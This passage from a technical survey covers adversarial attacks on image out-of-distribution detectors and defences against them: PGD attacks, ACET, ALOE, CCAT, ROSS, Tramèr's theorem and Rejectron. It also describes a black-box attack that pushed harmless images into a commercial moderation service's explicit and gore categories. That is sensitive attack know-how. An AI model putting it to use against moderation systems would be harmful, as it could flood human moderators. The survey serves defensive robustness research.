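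## 2019 onwards: noise optimised against the detector

Most detectors have no certificate, so the only way to learn how badly they can fail is to attack them. Before 2019, most tests used unaltered noise and photographs. Researchers then began to change each pixel value by a limited amount to raise the detector's score. This can reverse a test's result. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained on blurred noise had an average confidence of 10% on such noise, but 98.5% after they altered the noise to raise the network's confidence.

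### Searching in two directions

Suppose that a detector gives image x the score s(x), which is high for familiar images, and that an attacker may add a change δ in which no pixel value moves by more than ε. He can then attack in either of two directions:

raise an unfamiliar image: max over δ of s(x + δ)

lower a genuine image: min over δ of s(x + δ)

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate both kinds of attack with traffic signs. Raising the score of a mailbox could make a car treat it as a stop sign, while lowering the score of a real stop sign could make the car ignore it. They believe they were the first to study attacks that lower the scores of known objects. They think the detector should accept a slightly altered stop sign because it is still a known object, whereas some defences deliberately reject altered pictures.

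The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. To raise a score, it repeats this step:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η · sign(∇ₓ s(x_t)))

The gradient ∇ₓ s gives the effect of each pixel value on the score, and each step moves every value by η in the direction that raises the score. The projection Π then limits each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a pixel value of 100 out of 255 can rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108. It then stays at 108 unless the gradient changes sign. To lower a score, the attacker subtracts the step.

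ODIN alters the image with a single gradient step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, which makes the search for inputs that fool the detector much stronger, because the gradient changes as the image changes. PGD may still miss the worst input, so a detector's performance under PGD is an upper limit on its worst-case performance.

### How far existing detectors fell

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) attacked two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and the classifier that Lee and colleagues trained with generated images. For each unfamiliar image, the attack used 100 PGD steps to raise the probability of a randomly chosen class. The table gives FPR95 for the altered images.

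| Starting image | ODIN, ε = 8/255 | ODIN, ε = 16/255 | Generated-image training, ε = 8/255 | Generated-image training, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

ODIN had rejected more than 78% of each set before the attack. In the table, which uses a DenseNet, noise looks like the safest starting image for ODIN, but with a Wide ResNet, ODIN accepted nearly 100% of the altered noise.

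Lee and colleagues' classifier appears more robust, since it never accepted more than 47.5% of the optimised inputs. Its acceptance rate stayed well below 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on how much the attack could change an image. But with no limit, an attacker could turn any image into a genuine CIFAR-10 picture, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the search must have missed inputs that the detector would accept. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients gave the search little useful information. If so, the classifier's lower acceptance rates may be due more to the weakness of the attack than to the classifier's robustness.

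Chen and colleagues used a much smaller change, ε = 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file. They altered both the genuine and the unfamiliar pictures, using ten PGD steps for each. The search made the class probabilities as even as possible for genuine pictures and lowered their entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, for unfamiliar ones. With ten classes, entropy is 2.30 when the probabilities are even and 0 when one class has all the probability. On a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, the attack reduced the average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images from 98.5% to 25.1% and raised FPR95 from 4.5% to 99.99%.

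An AUROC of 25.1% is worse than random guessing, which scores 50% under any attack. Reversing the detector's decisions wouldn't help in practice, because the detector would then fail on unaltered images.

### Defended classifiers attacked from noise

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which a network trains on PGD-altered copies of its training images. Another training method also gives a proven limit on the errors that small changes to those images can cause. Sehwag and colleagues tested both defences with attacks that started from unfamiliar images. The table gives the share of attacks that made the network choose a randomly selected class.

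| Starting image | Digits, adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | Digits, provable training, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | 1.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 97.2% | 44.9% | 72.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 87.9% | 79.0% |

Attacks on digits almost always failed against the digit network with provable training, but attacks that started from noise usually succeeded. The proof covers only images close to digits, so these results don't contradict it. Because the training had no examples of noise, it didn't limit how the scores could change around noise images.

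The comparison is slightly unfair to the defences, because an attack that starts from noise doesn't have to overcome evidence for a correct class, as an attack on a photo of a frog does. However, the success rate fell from 87.9% to 7.1% when Sehwag and colleagues targeted the class to which the CIFAR-10 network gave the lowest probability for each noise image. An attacker who only needs high confidence in some class doesn't have to target that one.

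They also attacked a commercial content-moderation service run by Clarifai, whose weights they could not see. They estimated its gradients from its answers to an average of about 3,000 queries. They started with ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten images of Gaussian noise, all of which the service labeled "safe". The attack moved all thirty into the categories for suggestive or explicit material, gore and drugs, at an average confidence of 0.7. Someone could use such images to flood human moderators with harmless pictures.

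### Training against the search

If random noise gives too little protection, one can run the attack during training and teach the network to resist what it finds. Most of the methods that followed are versions of one problem:

min over θ of: E_in[max over δ of L_in(x + δ, y)] + λ · E_out[max over δ of L_out(x + δ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L_in is the loss on a known picture with label y, and L_out is the loss on a negative example. Each inner maximisation searches for the change to the image that most increases the loss, usually by PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. The methods differ in whether they attack the known pictures, the negative examples or both, and in where the negative examples come from.

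In adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), Hein and colleagues attack only the negative examples, which are all noise. They make half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by drawing pixel values uniformly at random, then blur every image and stretch its contrast back to the full range. The loss is the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. For each noise image, they use 40 PGD steps to search within ε = 0.3, a very large change, for an image that the network classifies more confidently. The altered images still look like noise, so the network is not trained to be unsure about anything resembling a known object.

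The table compares three CIFAR-10 networks by AUROC. The second trained on the same noise without the search.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Random noise | Optimised noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blurred noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Optimised noise | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Classrooms | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

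Training on random noise protected the network completely against random noise but not at all against noise found by the search. ACET resisted both, with little or no loss of accuracy. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for the other two networks. On the other datasets, its error rate was at most 0.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary training.

The test attack used the same type of noise and the same limit on the change as training, but it was a stronger search, with 200 steps instead of 40. Protection carried over only partly to other images. On CIFAR-100 pictures and classrooms, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than one with ordinary training. A network trained on house numbers gained more, though its test was easier because classrooms look nothing like house numbers. Its FPR95 on classrooms was 32.4% with ordinary training, 8.4% when trained with random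 noise and 1.2% when trained with optimised noise.

Another kind of meaningless image could still fool ACET. In Hein and colleagues' test, static that had been scaled up and clipped fooled ordinary networks almost every time. The ACET network for house numbers gave over 95% confidence to 50.2% of these images, compared with 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network and none for the digit and CIFAR-100 networks. At the median scaling factor for the house-number network, about 98% of the pixel values are at the maximum, so the image is nearly white.

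### Real images as starting points

Sehwag and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network a reject class and, during training, attacked both the known pictures and the negative examples with ε = 8/255. They needed only 5,000 negative examples. With ImageNet photographs in the reject class, 7.4% of attacks starting from other ImageNet photographs produced the attacker's chosen class, compared with 44.9% after adversarial training without a reject class. The resistance partly carried over between datasets. When the negative examples came from VOC12, another collection of photographs of everyday objects, 15.8% of attacks starting from ImageNet photographs succeeded.

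Adding the reject class lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point with one set of negative examples and 3.1 points with four. Adversarial training on the known pictures lowered accuracy much more, from 95.1% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures for an ordinary network of the same design to 87.2%. None of the four sets was noise, although noise had been the most successful starting point for attacks on the adversarially trained network. Sehwag and colleagues describe resistance to all unfamiliar inputs as the main unsolved problem.

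Chen and colleagues proposed ALOE, which adds the same two searches to outlier exposure. ALOE alters each known picture to make the correct label less likely, and each web photograph to make the probabilities less even, then trains the network to undo both effects. They used ε = 1/255, with two search steps in training and ten in testing. To see which parts helped, they also trained networks with only some of them. The table gives AUROC for the confidence score before and after the attack in both directions, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images.

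| Training | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% → 73.3% | 91.6% → 10.3% | 71.9% → 2.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.9% → 96.1% | 98.5% → 25.1% | 87.7% → 2.9% |
| Attacked known pictures, no outliers | 98.7% → 94.8% | 87.2% → 66.7% | 71.8% → 41.3% |
| Attacked known pictures, unaltered outliers | 99.9% → 98.4% | 97.8% → 78.4% | 84.6% → 53.8% |
| ALOE: both attacked | 99.8% → 99.0% | 98.3% → 91.3% | 83.7% → 61.2% |

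Attacking the known pictures during training accounts for much of the improvement, and attacking the outliers as well adds another 13 points on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues report that ALOE barely changed accuracy on unaltered pictures. The resistance also held on new photographs, from test sets different from the web photographs used in training.

ALOE would be less safe in use than its AUROC figures suggest. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 54.0% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold, and the CIFAR-100 network accepted 92.0%. Adding ODIN's score reduced these rates to 41.6% and 88.5%. But the attack search used the ordinary softmax probabilities, without ODIN's temperature or nudge, so some of that gain might disappear under an attack on the full detector.

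A partly trained network already rejects many of the photographs in a large web collection easily. These photographs produce almost no gradient, and altering them slightly may not change that. *ATOM* (2020), from the same group, therefore uses outlier mining, which selects outliers near the boundary between accepted and rejected images. If only 1% of the photographs lie near the boundary, a random batch of 128 contains about one of them, while a search through 12,800 candidates could find enough to fill the batch.

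The paper illustrates this with known data in Gaussian clusters and outliers spread evenly outside them. Training on randomly chosen outliers leaves a loose boundary, so an attacker can push an outlier from just outside it to the accepted side. Training on outliers near the boundary moves it closer to the known data and leaves a margin. This method addresses only attacks that raise a score, which are ATOM's main concern. It may also make the classifier worse at rejecting noise, as Hendrycks and colleagues found when they favoured difficult outliers.

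*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) introduced RATIO, which attacks both known pictures and outliers, as ALOE does, but limits the straight-line length of the change instead of the change to each value. The weight λ has the same meaning as in CCU. The paper reports that adding attacked outliers can improve accuracy even on known pictures, both unaltered and attacked. It attributes this to the network learning to ignore misleading features in outliers, and then in known pictures too. As evidence, it notes that a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET, which attacks only negative examples, still correctly labeled 52.3% of known pictures under attacks of length up to 0.5.

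### Larger changes, other distances, closer outliers

Defences that resisted small changes to an image mostly failed against larger ones. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri et al., 2022) retested existing defences using PGD attacks on the whole detection system, with larger changes to both known and unfamiliar images. Almost all the defences did worse than random guessing. ALOE's main results had come from changes of only 1/255, although Sehwag and colleagues had already used 8/255 and 16/255.

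The type of limit also matters. Changing every value of a CIFAR-size image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of 1.74, more than three times RATIO's limit of 0.5. But a change within RATIO's limit can move a single value by half its range, which a limit of 8/255 per value forbids. Neither set of changes contains the other, so training a network against one leaves out many of the changes allowed by the other. The tests of ACET and ALOE limited the change to each value, so they don't show how either would handle an attack like SPOOF, which changes a small number of pixels by any amount.

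As a remedy, Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). A network already trained to resist attacks turns each image into features. A generator produces artificial outliers, and a discriminator learns to separate known inputs from real and artificial outliers. During training, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used PGD to attack the known images and the real outliers, but not the artificial ones, because attacking those made training unstable. They report much higher AUROC under attack than any earlier method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, along with high accuracy and good detection on unaltered images.

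Later work paid more attention to which outliers to attack. *RODEO* (2025) reports that outliers similar to the known pictures in content and style are far more useful for this training than distant ones. This is consistent with ACET's failure to improve the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100, since ACET trained on noise, which is about as distant as an outlier can be. RODEO therefore synthesises outliers to suit the known data and trains a classifier, under attack, to tell the two apart. The outliers must be varied and close to the known pictures but still clearly different in meaning. If they were not clearly different, the network would learn to reject some pictures it should accept, as happened when GOOD treated web photographs of dogs as outliers for CIFAR-10.

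AROS, the method in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024), creates artificial outliers among the network's features instead of as images. It also tries to make the features stable in Lyapunov's sense, in which a dynamical system disturbed slightly from its resting point stays close to it. If an attacker's small change to an image acts as such a disturbance, it should have little effect on the features the detector uses. An extra layer then classifies the stabilised features as known or unfamiliar.

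### Scoring noisy copies

All of these defences require special training. ROSS, which Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio propose in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, works with a finished classifier and any existing score. It adds Gaussian noise to 25 copies of an image and computes the score of each. It then takes the median score, S_med, and the median absolute deviation, σ_med, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from S_med. The final score is:

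S_ROSS = min(S_95, S_med) + max(0, S_med − S_95) · (1 + λ/σ_med)

S_95 is the level that the median exceeds for 95% of held-out genuine pictures, and λ is 0.05. If the median is below S_95, the formula returns it unchanged. Above S_95, the formula adds a bonus to the excess, and the bonus is larger if the copies' scores agree.

Suppose S_95 is 6 and two images both have a median of 8. The first has a σ_med of 0.1, so it scores 6 + 2 × 1.5 = 9. The second has a σ_med of 1, so it scores 6 + 2 × 1.05 = 8.1. An image with a median of 5, which is below S_95, scores 5 however steady it is. Without this rule, an image that the network steadily scored as unfamiliar would get a bonus for steadiness.

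The bonus relies on the scores of unfamiliar images varying more under noise than those of genuine images. They did for CIFAR-10, where σ_med alone had an average AUROC of 70.5%. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the AUROC was 34.4% and 38.4%, so the scores of genuine images usually varied more. On these two datasets the full formula did almost exactly as well as the median alone, so most of its benefit must come from the median.

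Stoica and colleagues tested the two directions of attack separately, with 40 PGD steps. The table gives the average AUROC for the classifier's confidence, alone and then with ROSS.

| Known images and largest change | Genuine pictures lowered | Unfamiliar pictures raised |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.4% → 77.7% | 57.8% → 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 48.7% → 69.7% | 25.1% → 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 27.9% → 52.3% | 3.8% → 52.7% |
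| CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 49.7% → 60.7% | 43.1% → 61.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 4/255 | 32.4% → 52.7% | 21.8% → 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 18.5% → 38.0% | 5.7% → 37.5% |

Unlike some earlier methods, ROSS did about equally well whether an attack lowered the scores of genuine pictures or raised those of unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, with an attack of 4/255, PRO, a detector that slightly alters images to lower their scores, had an AUROC of 72.4% against the first kind of attack but only 47.6% against the second. ROSS, with the same underlying score, had 74.3% and 74.6%. At 8/255, however, ROSS with plain confidence as its underlying score was barely better than chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on CIFAR-100. With the best of four underlying scores, its AUROC was still only 59% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar sets contained digits, textures and photographs but no noise images.

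Adding more noise to the copies makes the detector more resistant to attack, up to a point, but worsens detection on unaltered images. With another underlying score and noise with a standard deviation of 0.025, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% on unaltered images to 18.9% under attacks that altered unfamiliar images by up to 8/255. With a standard deviation of 0.1, which Stoica and colleagues chose, it fell from 84.7% to 54.3%, and with 0.25, from 58.8% to 50.5%.

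ROSS resembles randomised smoothing, but at these strengths the smoothing guarantee would be useless. If the noise and the attack use the same 0-to-1 pixel scale, changing every value by 2/255 moves a CIFAR-size image a Euclidean distance of 0.43, more than four times the standard deviation of the noise. The guarantee would then allow an image with 1% of its noisy copies above a threshold to become one with 98% above it. The resistance in the table is therefore an experimental result and depends on the quality of the attack.

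The attacks in the table followed the gradient of the underlying score for a single image, without the noisy copies, and ROSS then scored the result. Stoica and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over noisy copies gives the search a less reliable direction, and they cite earlier work that found no advantage in averaging at such low noise levels. They also ran one adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, aimed directly at the ROSS score, with five noisy copies and ε = 4/255. It did less damage than the plain attack, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower.

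This is some evidence that ROSS does not merely hide its gradients, but one brief test with five copies leaves a lot untried. An attack designed around a defence should be able to do at least as much damage as one that ignores it, because the attacker can always fall back on the simpler method. When it does less, the most likely reason is that the search needs more steps, more copies or a better objective. The ROSS formula suggests one such objective. σ_med is in the denominator, so the bonus has no upper limit, and an attacker could look for an unfamiliar image whose noisy copies all receive nearly the same high score.

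## 2019 onwards: rejecting attacks not seen in training

A defence trained against small changes to every pixel may fail against larger changes or arbitrary changes to a few pixels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) asked in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* whether a network trained to give low confidence on images altered by one kind of attack also does so for other kinds.

Ordinary adversarial training trains a classifier to be confident in the correct label for every change to an image within a set limit, but not how to respond to larger changes. Attacks that go just past the limit often succeed. The classifier can't stay confident in one class however far the image changes, because some changes lead to pictures of other classes, but it can spread its confidence evenly over the classes for almost any larger change.

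### A target that fades as the change grows

In confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), half of each batch consists of unaltered pictures with their usual labels. For the other half, PGD looks for the change that gives the highest confidence to any wrong class. If s is the largest change to any pixel value and ε is the limit, the training target for a picture with true label y is:

λ = (1 − min(1, s/ε))^10

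t_y = λ + (1 − λ)/K

t_k = (1 − λ)/K for every other class k

With ten classes, the target fades quickly:

| Size of the change | Label weight λ | Target for the true label | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A tenth of the limit | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half the limit | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| The limit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Stutz and colleagues also proved, for a tiny example, that CCAT can avoid a loss of accuracy that adversarial training cannot. The example has only two possible pictures, exactly ε apart. One belongs to class A and makes up 70% of the data, and the other belongs to class B. Adversarial training moves each picture onto the other, so the classifier is trained to give the same input both labels. The best classifier it can produce labels everything A, which is wrong 30% of the time. CCAT instead trains the classifier to assign equal probability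 to both classes for the moved pictures, so the best classifier makes no errors.

### Tests against other kinds of attack

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that it accepted 99% of correctly classified genuine pictures. They then ran up to seven attacks on each of 1,000 test pictures, most of which directly maximised the confidence in a wrong class, and kept the worst result for each picture. Their error measure is:

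error = (pictures with an accepted, mislabeled version) / (pictures with any accepted version)

A version of a picture is the picture itself or any alteration of it within the attack's limit. If the classifier rejects every version of 10 pictures out of 1,000, and an attacker finds versions of 200 others that the classifier accepts and mislabels, the error is 200/990, or 20.2%. Rejecting an altered picture never counts as an error, even if the alteration is slight.

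The table gives this error for a network trained with adversarial training and then for one trained with CCAT. Both networks trained on batches in which half the images were unaltered, and both could reject inputs. The last row instead gives the share of noise images each network accepted.

| Attack | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit per pixel value as in training | 1.7% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 39.1% | 62.7% → 68.4% |
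| Larger limit per pixel value | 100.0% → 11.9% | 88.4% → 53.1% | 93.7% → 92.4% |
| Limit on straight-line distance | 81.5% → 0.3% | 99.4% → 29.0% | 98.4% → 52.2% |
| Limit on the sum of all changes | 24.6% → 1.8% | 99.5% → 31.7% | 98.4% → 58.8% |
| Limit on the number of changed pixels | 23.9% → 14.8% | 73.6% → 3.5% | 74.4% → 23.0% |
| Any change to a narrow border | 73.7% → 0.2% | 33.6% → 3.7% | 78.7% → 66.1% |
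| Optimised noise | 100.0% → 0.0% | 86.3% → 0.0% | 75.0% → 0.0% |

The larger limit was 0.4 instead of 0.3 for digits and 0.06 instead of 0.03 for the others. CCAT did better than adversarial training against every unseen attack, though its advantage against larger changes on CIFAR-10 was tiny. The border attack, called an adversarial frame, could repaint a strip three pixels wide on the colour pictures. This strip covers about a third of the picture, more than the name suggests, which makes the 66.1% error on CIFAR-10 less surprising.

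For the last row, PGD started from uniform static and searched for a nearby image that the classifier would label with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues call the results distal adversarial examples. CCAT rejected all of them although it had never trained on noise, so in this case being unsure about attacked photographs carried over to a very different kind of input. A detector that rejects noise may still fail on attacked photographs. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector accepted only 2.4% of the optimised noise, but its error was 94.1% on pictures altered within the 0.03 limit.

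Training on more kinds of attack did not protect against unseen attacks as well as CCAT did. A CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks with three kinds of distance limit had an error of 88.5% when the limit on straight-line distance was larger than in training, compared with 52.2% for CCAT. However, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had a lower error than CCAT on the attack that both had trained against (43.5% compared with 68.4%), using a network with about ten times as many weights.

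CCAT lost little accuracy on unaltered pictures. Without rejection, its CIFAR-10 error was 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for ordinary training and 16.6% for adversarial training. Among accepted pictures, the error was 6.7% for CCAT and 7.4% for ordinary training.

Some attacks exposed weaknesses that others missed. On house numbers, the best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, but all the runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap for CCAT as evidence that it is harder to break. The gap also suggests that further attacks would have found more failures.

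### The cost of rejecting a slightly altered picture

The error measure does not count rejecting an altered picture as an error. Miller, Wang and Kesidis had argued for this in *When Not to Classify* (2017). An attacker may intercept and alter an honest user's picture, or he may send one of his own. If he sends his own and is the only one who receives the answer, a correct label helps nobody. Detecting the attack is useful in either case, because the operator can then block the sender, stop a self-driving car or take a new medical scan.

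Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, reply that rejection often has a price. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over. They therefore charge for a rejection according to the size r of the change that caused it. Two of their cost functions, for an attack limit ε, are:

step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

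ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

With a ramp and t = 2, rejecting a picture changed by a tenth of the limit gives a loss of 0.81, and rejecting one changed by half the limit gives 0.25. Accepting a picture and mislabeling it always gives a loss of 1. For each picture, the attacker chooses the result with the higher loss, and the total robust loss is the average of these losses over all test pictures.

Chen and colleagues re-tested CCAT with two new kinds of attack, one that searches for an accepted picture with the wrong label and one that searches for a slight change that causes a rejection. In the next table, the first two columns of results count only mislabeling and rejections of unaltered pictures as errors (α₀ = 0). The last column also counts rejections of pictures changed by up to a twentieth of the limit.

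| Known images and limit | Adversarial training | CCAT | CCAT, slight changes also charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 8.4% | 16.8% | 92.6% |
| Digits, 0.4 | 100.0% | 24.5% | 99.4% |
| House numbers, 8/255 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 100.0% |
| House numbers, 16/255 | 88.2% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 89.5% | 91.2% | 100.0% |

Charging for slight changes raised the loss of adversarial training by at most 0.1 percentage points.

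In the re-test, CCAT kept its advantage on digits but lost it on house numbers. With the larger limit, Stutz and colleagues had measured an error of 53.1% on house numbers, while Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 94.5%. Chen and colleagues also count rejected genuine pictures and use a limit of 16/255, slightly above 0.06, but these differences are far too small to explain a gap of 41 points. They attribute CCAT's poor result to their stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, the two groups got almost the same result for the larger limit. Chen and colleagues varied only the size of the change per pixel value, so they did not re-test the results for the other limits, the borders or the noise with these attacks.

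The last column follows largely from CCAT's own targets. Stutz and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.6 on house numbers. A change of one brightness step (1/255) is 13% of the 0.03 limit and lowers the target for the true label to 0.32. A network that matched its targets exactly would therefore reject any picture that the training attack had altered by one step. With a less steep target, the network would reject fewer such pictures, but Stutz and colleagues chose a steep one because they wanted the network's output to be nearly flat by the time the change reached the limit.

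### A detector implies a classifier

Miller and colleagues proposed that machines could detect attacks even where people could see nothing wrong, and many researchers have assumed that detecting an attacked picture is easier than labeling it correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, if computing time is unlimited, the advantage is at most a factor of two in the distance between the original and attacked pictures.

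Suppose that a detector handles picture x correctly up to distance ε. It gives x the right label, and it either rejects every altered version within ε or gives it the right label too. An attacker now sends an altered version x̂ that is at most ε/2 from x. A classifier that never rejects can work as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂ and returns the label if the detector accepts.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture.

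The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector accepts it, so by assumption its label is right. The classifier therefore gives the right label after any change of up to ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

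The second step may take impossibly long, because no efficient method is known for searching a ball around an image when the detector is a deep network. But the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that this makes the result informative, because evidence suggests that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, limits how robust classifiers are.

The theorem makes it possible to check a claimed detector by halving the distance and comparing the claim with the best classifier known at that halved distance. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. For the Mahalanobis detector, the published figures imply that at least 81% of CIFAR-10 pictures are safe from changes of up to 20/255. That would give a classifier with 81% accuracy under changes of up to 10/255, where the best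 known classifier reached 59%. Stutz and colleagues measured a 94.1% error for the detector at a limit of less than 8/255, which suggests that the claim was wrong. Another detector was claimed to protect digits against changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, but at that distance an attacker could send the other digit instead.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and treated the results as evidence about all attacks. Failing his check does not prove a claim false, because the detector might really contain a breakthrough in classification, and passing does not prove it true. CCAT passes easily on CIFAR-10 because its error of 68.4% at distance 0.03 implies a classifier that is right about 32% of the time at half that distance, where adversarial training already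 achieves about 79%.

Results for certified defences closely match the theorem. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 provably classified 39% of images correctly under changes of 4/255. A certified detector provably handled 37% under changes twice as large, 8/255.

The theorem applies to altered pictures of known classes, which have a correct label to recover. It does not make static hard to reject, because there is usually no picture of a known class near it. The theorem also requires a proper measure of distance, so it does not cover attacks that paint a patch of a given size anywhere on the picture.

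### Rejecting pictures near a boundary

Tramèr's theorem also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2, one can build a detector for changes of up to ε by rejecting any picture that has another picture within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. Searching exactly for such a picture is again too slow, but Chen and colleagues built an approximate version called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR runs a short PGD search around each incoming picture, trying to change the label given by an adversarially trained classifier. If the search succeeds, CPR rejects the picture.

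Suppose that every unaltered picture is at least 0.75ε from the nearest boundary between classes, and that the detector rejects everything within 0.25ε of a boundary. A change of up to 0.5ε leaves the picture at least 0.25ε from the boundary, so it keeps its correct label. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker has to move the picture across the boundary and through the rejection zone on the far side, a distance of at least ε. Without rejection, 0.75ε would be enough. The detector rejects only pictures with changes larger than 0.5ε, and Chen and colleagues penalize rejection less for these larger changes.

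For CIFAR-10, CPR searched within 0.0055 of each pixel value, or less than one and a half steps of brightness, a radius chosen so that it rejected about 5% of correctly classified genuine pictures. On a network with ordinary adversarial training, CPR's total robust loss was 43.3% for attacks limited to 8/255 and 82.9% for those limited to 16/255, compared with 50.0% and 89.5% for a confidence threshold on the same kind of network. Penalizing the rejection of slightly changed pictures made no difference to either CPR figure. On digits with an attack limit of 0.4, CPR reduced the loss from 100.0% to 9.6%.

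These figures come from attacks designed specifically against CPR. An attacker has to find a picture that keeps its wrong label after the defender's own search. The exact gradient through that search can't be calculated, so Chen and colleagues used an approximate one. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, left 64.2% of house-number pictures safe, while the best attack aimed at CPR left 56.7%. CPR needs ten extra forward and backward passes for every picture. At 16/255, it still fails on about four in five CIFAR-10 pictures.

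### Learning when the test inputs can be anything

All of these results assume a limit on how much an attacker can change a picture. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues removed that limit in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). They point out that real spammers get explicit images past filters with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over part of the picture.

Their theorem covers two-class problems and has three main conditions. First, the true labeling rule must be the same in training and in use, and must belong to a known family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension d. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the family can assign every possible combination of the two labels.) Second, the learner must be allowed to abstain. Third, it must receive the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before rejecting any of them.

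The last condition is needed because any trained classifier probably misclassifies some input, and an adversary who finds one can fill the batch with copies of it. Each copy may look normal on its own, but a dense cluster of them is suspicious. The condition is easier to meet in a filter that checks a day's uploads together than in a car that must react to each sign immediately.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then looks for another classifier c in the family that agrees with h on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no such c remains, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

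This works because the true labeling rule f is itself one of the candidates for c, and it agrees with h on the training inputs, where h makes no errors. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs that it still accepts, f would disagree with h on all of those errors, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm doesn't need to know f.

Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it should seldom reject new inputs from the same source. With n training and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of test inputs misclassified and the share of genuine inputs rejected are at most:

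ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10, a million inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, this is about 2%. The bound holds even if the adversary knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm.

However, the theorem sets no fixed limit on how many test inputs the learner rejects. If an adversary has replaced 30% of a batch, Rejectron may reject all of those and up to ε* more. If he has replaced the whole batch, it may reject everything. The learner may also need more data than in ordinary learning, where the error can shrink roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in this setting, for some families, no algorithm can do better than a constant times √(d/n), so reducing errors and rejections tenfold may require a hundred times as many training and test inputs.

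The guarantee weakens further if no classifier in the family is perfect. If the best one misclassifies a fraction η of both training and test inputs, the unavoidable errors and rejections can be on the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

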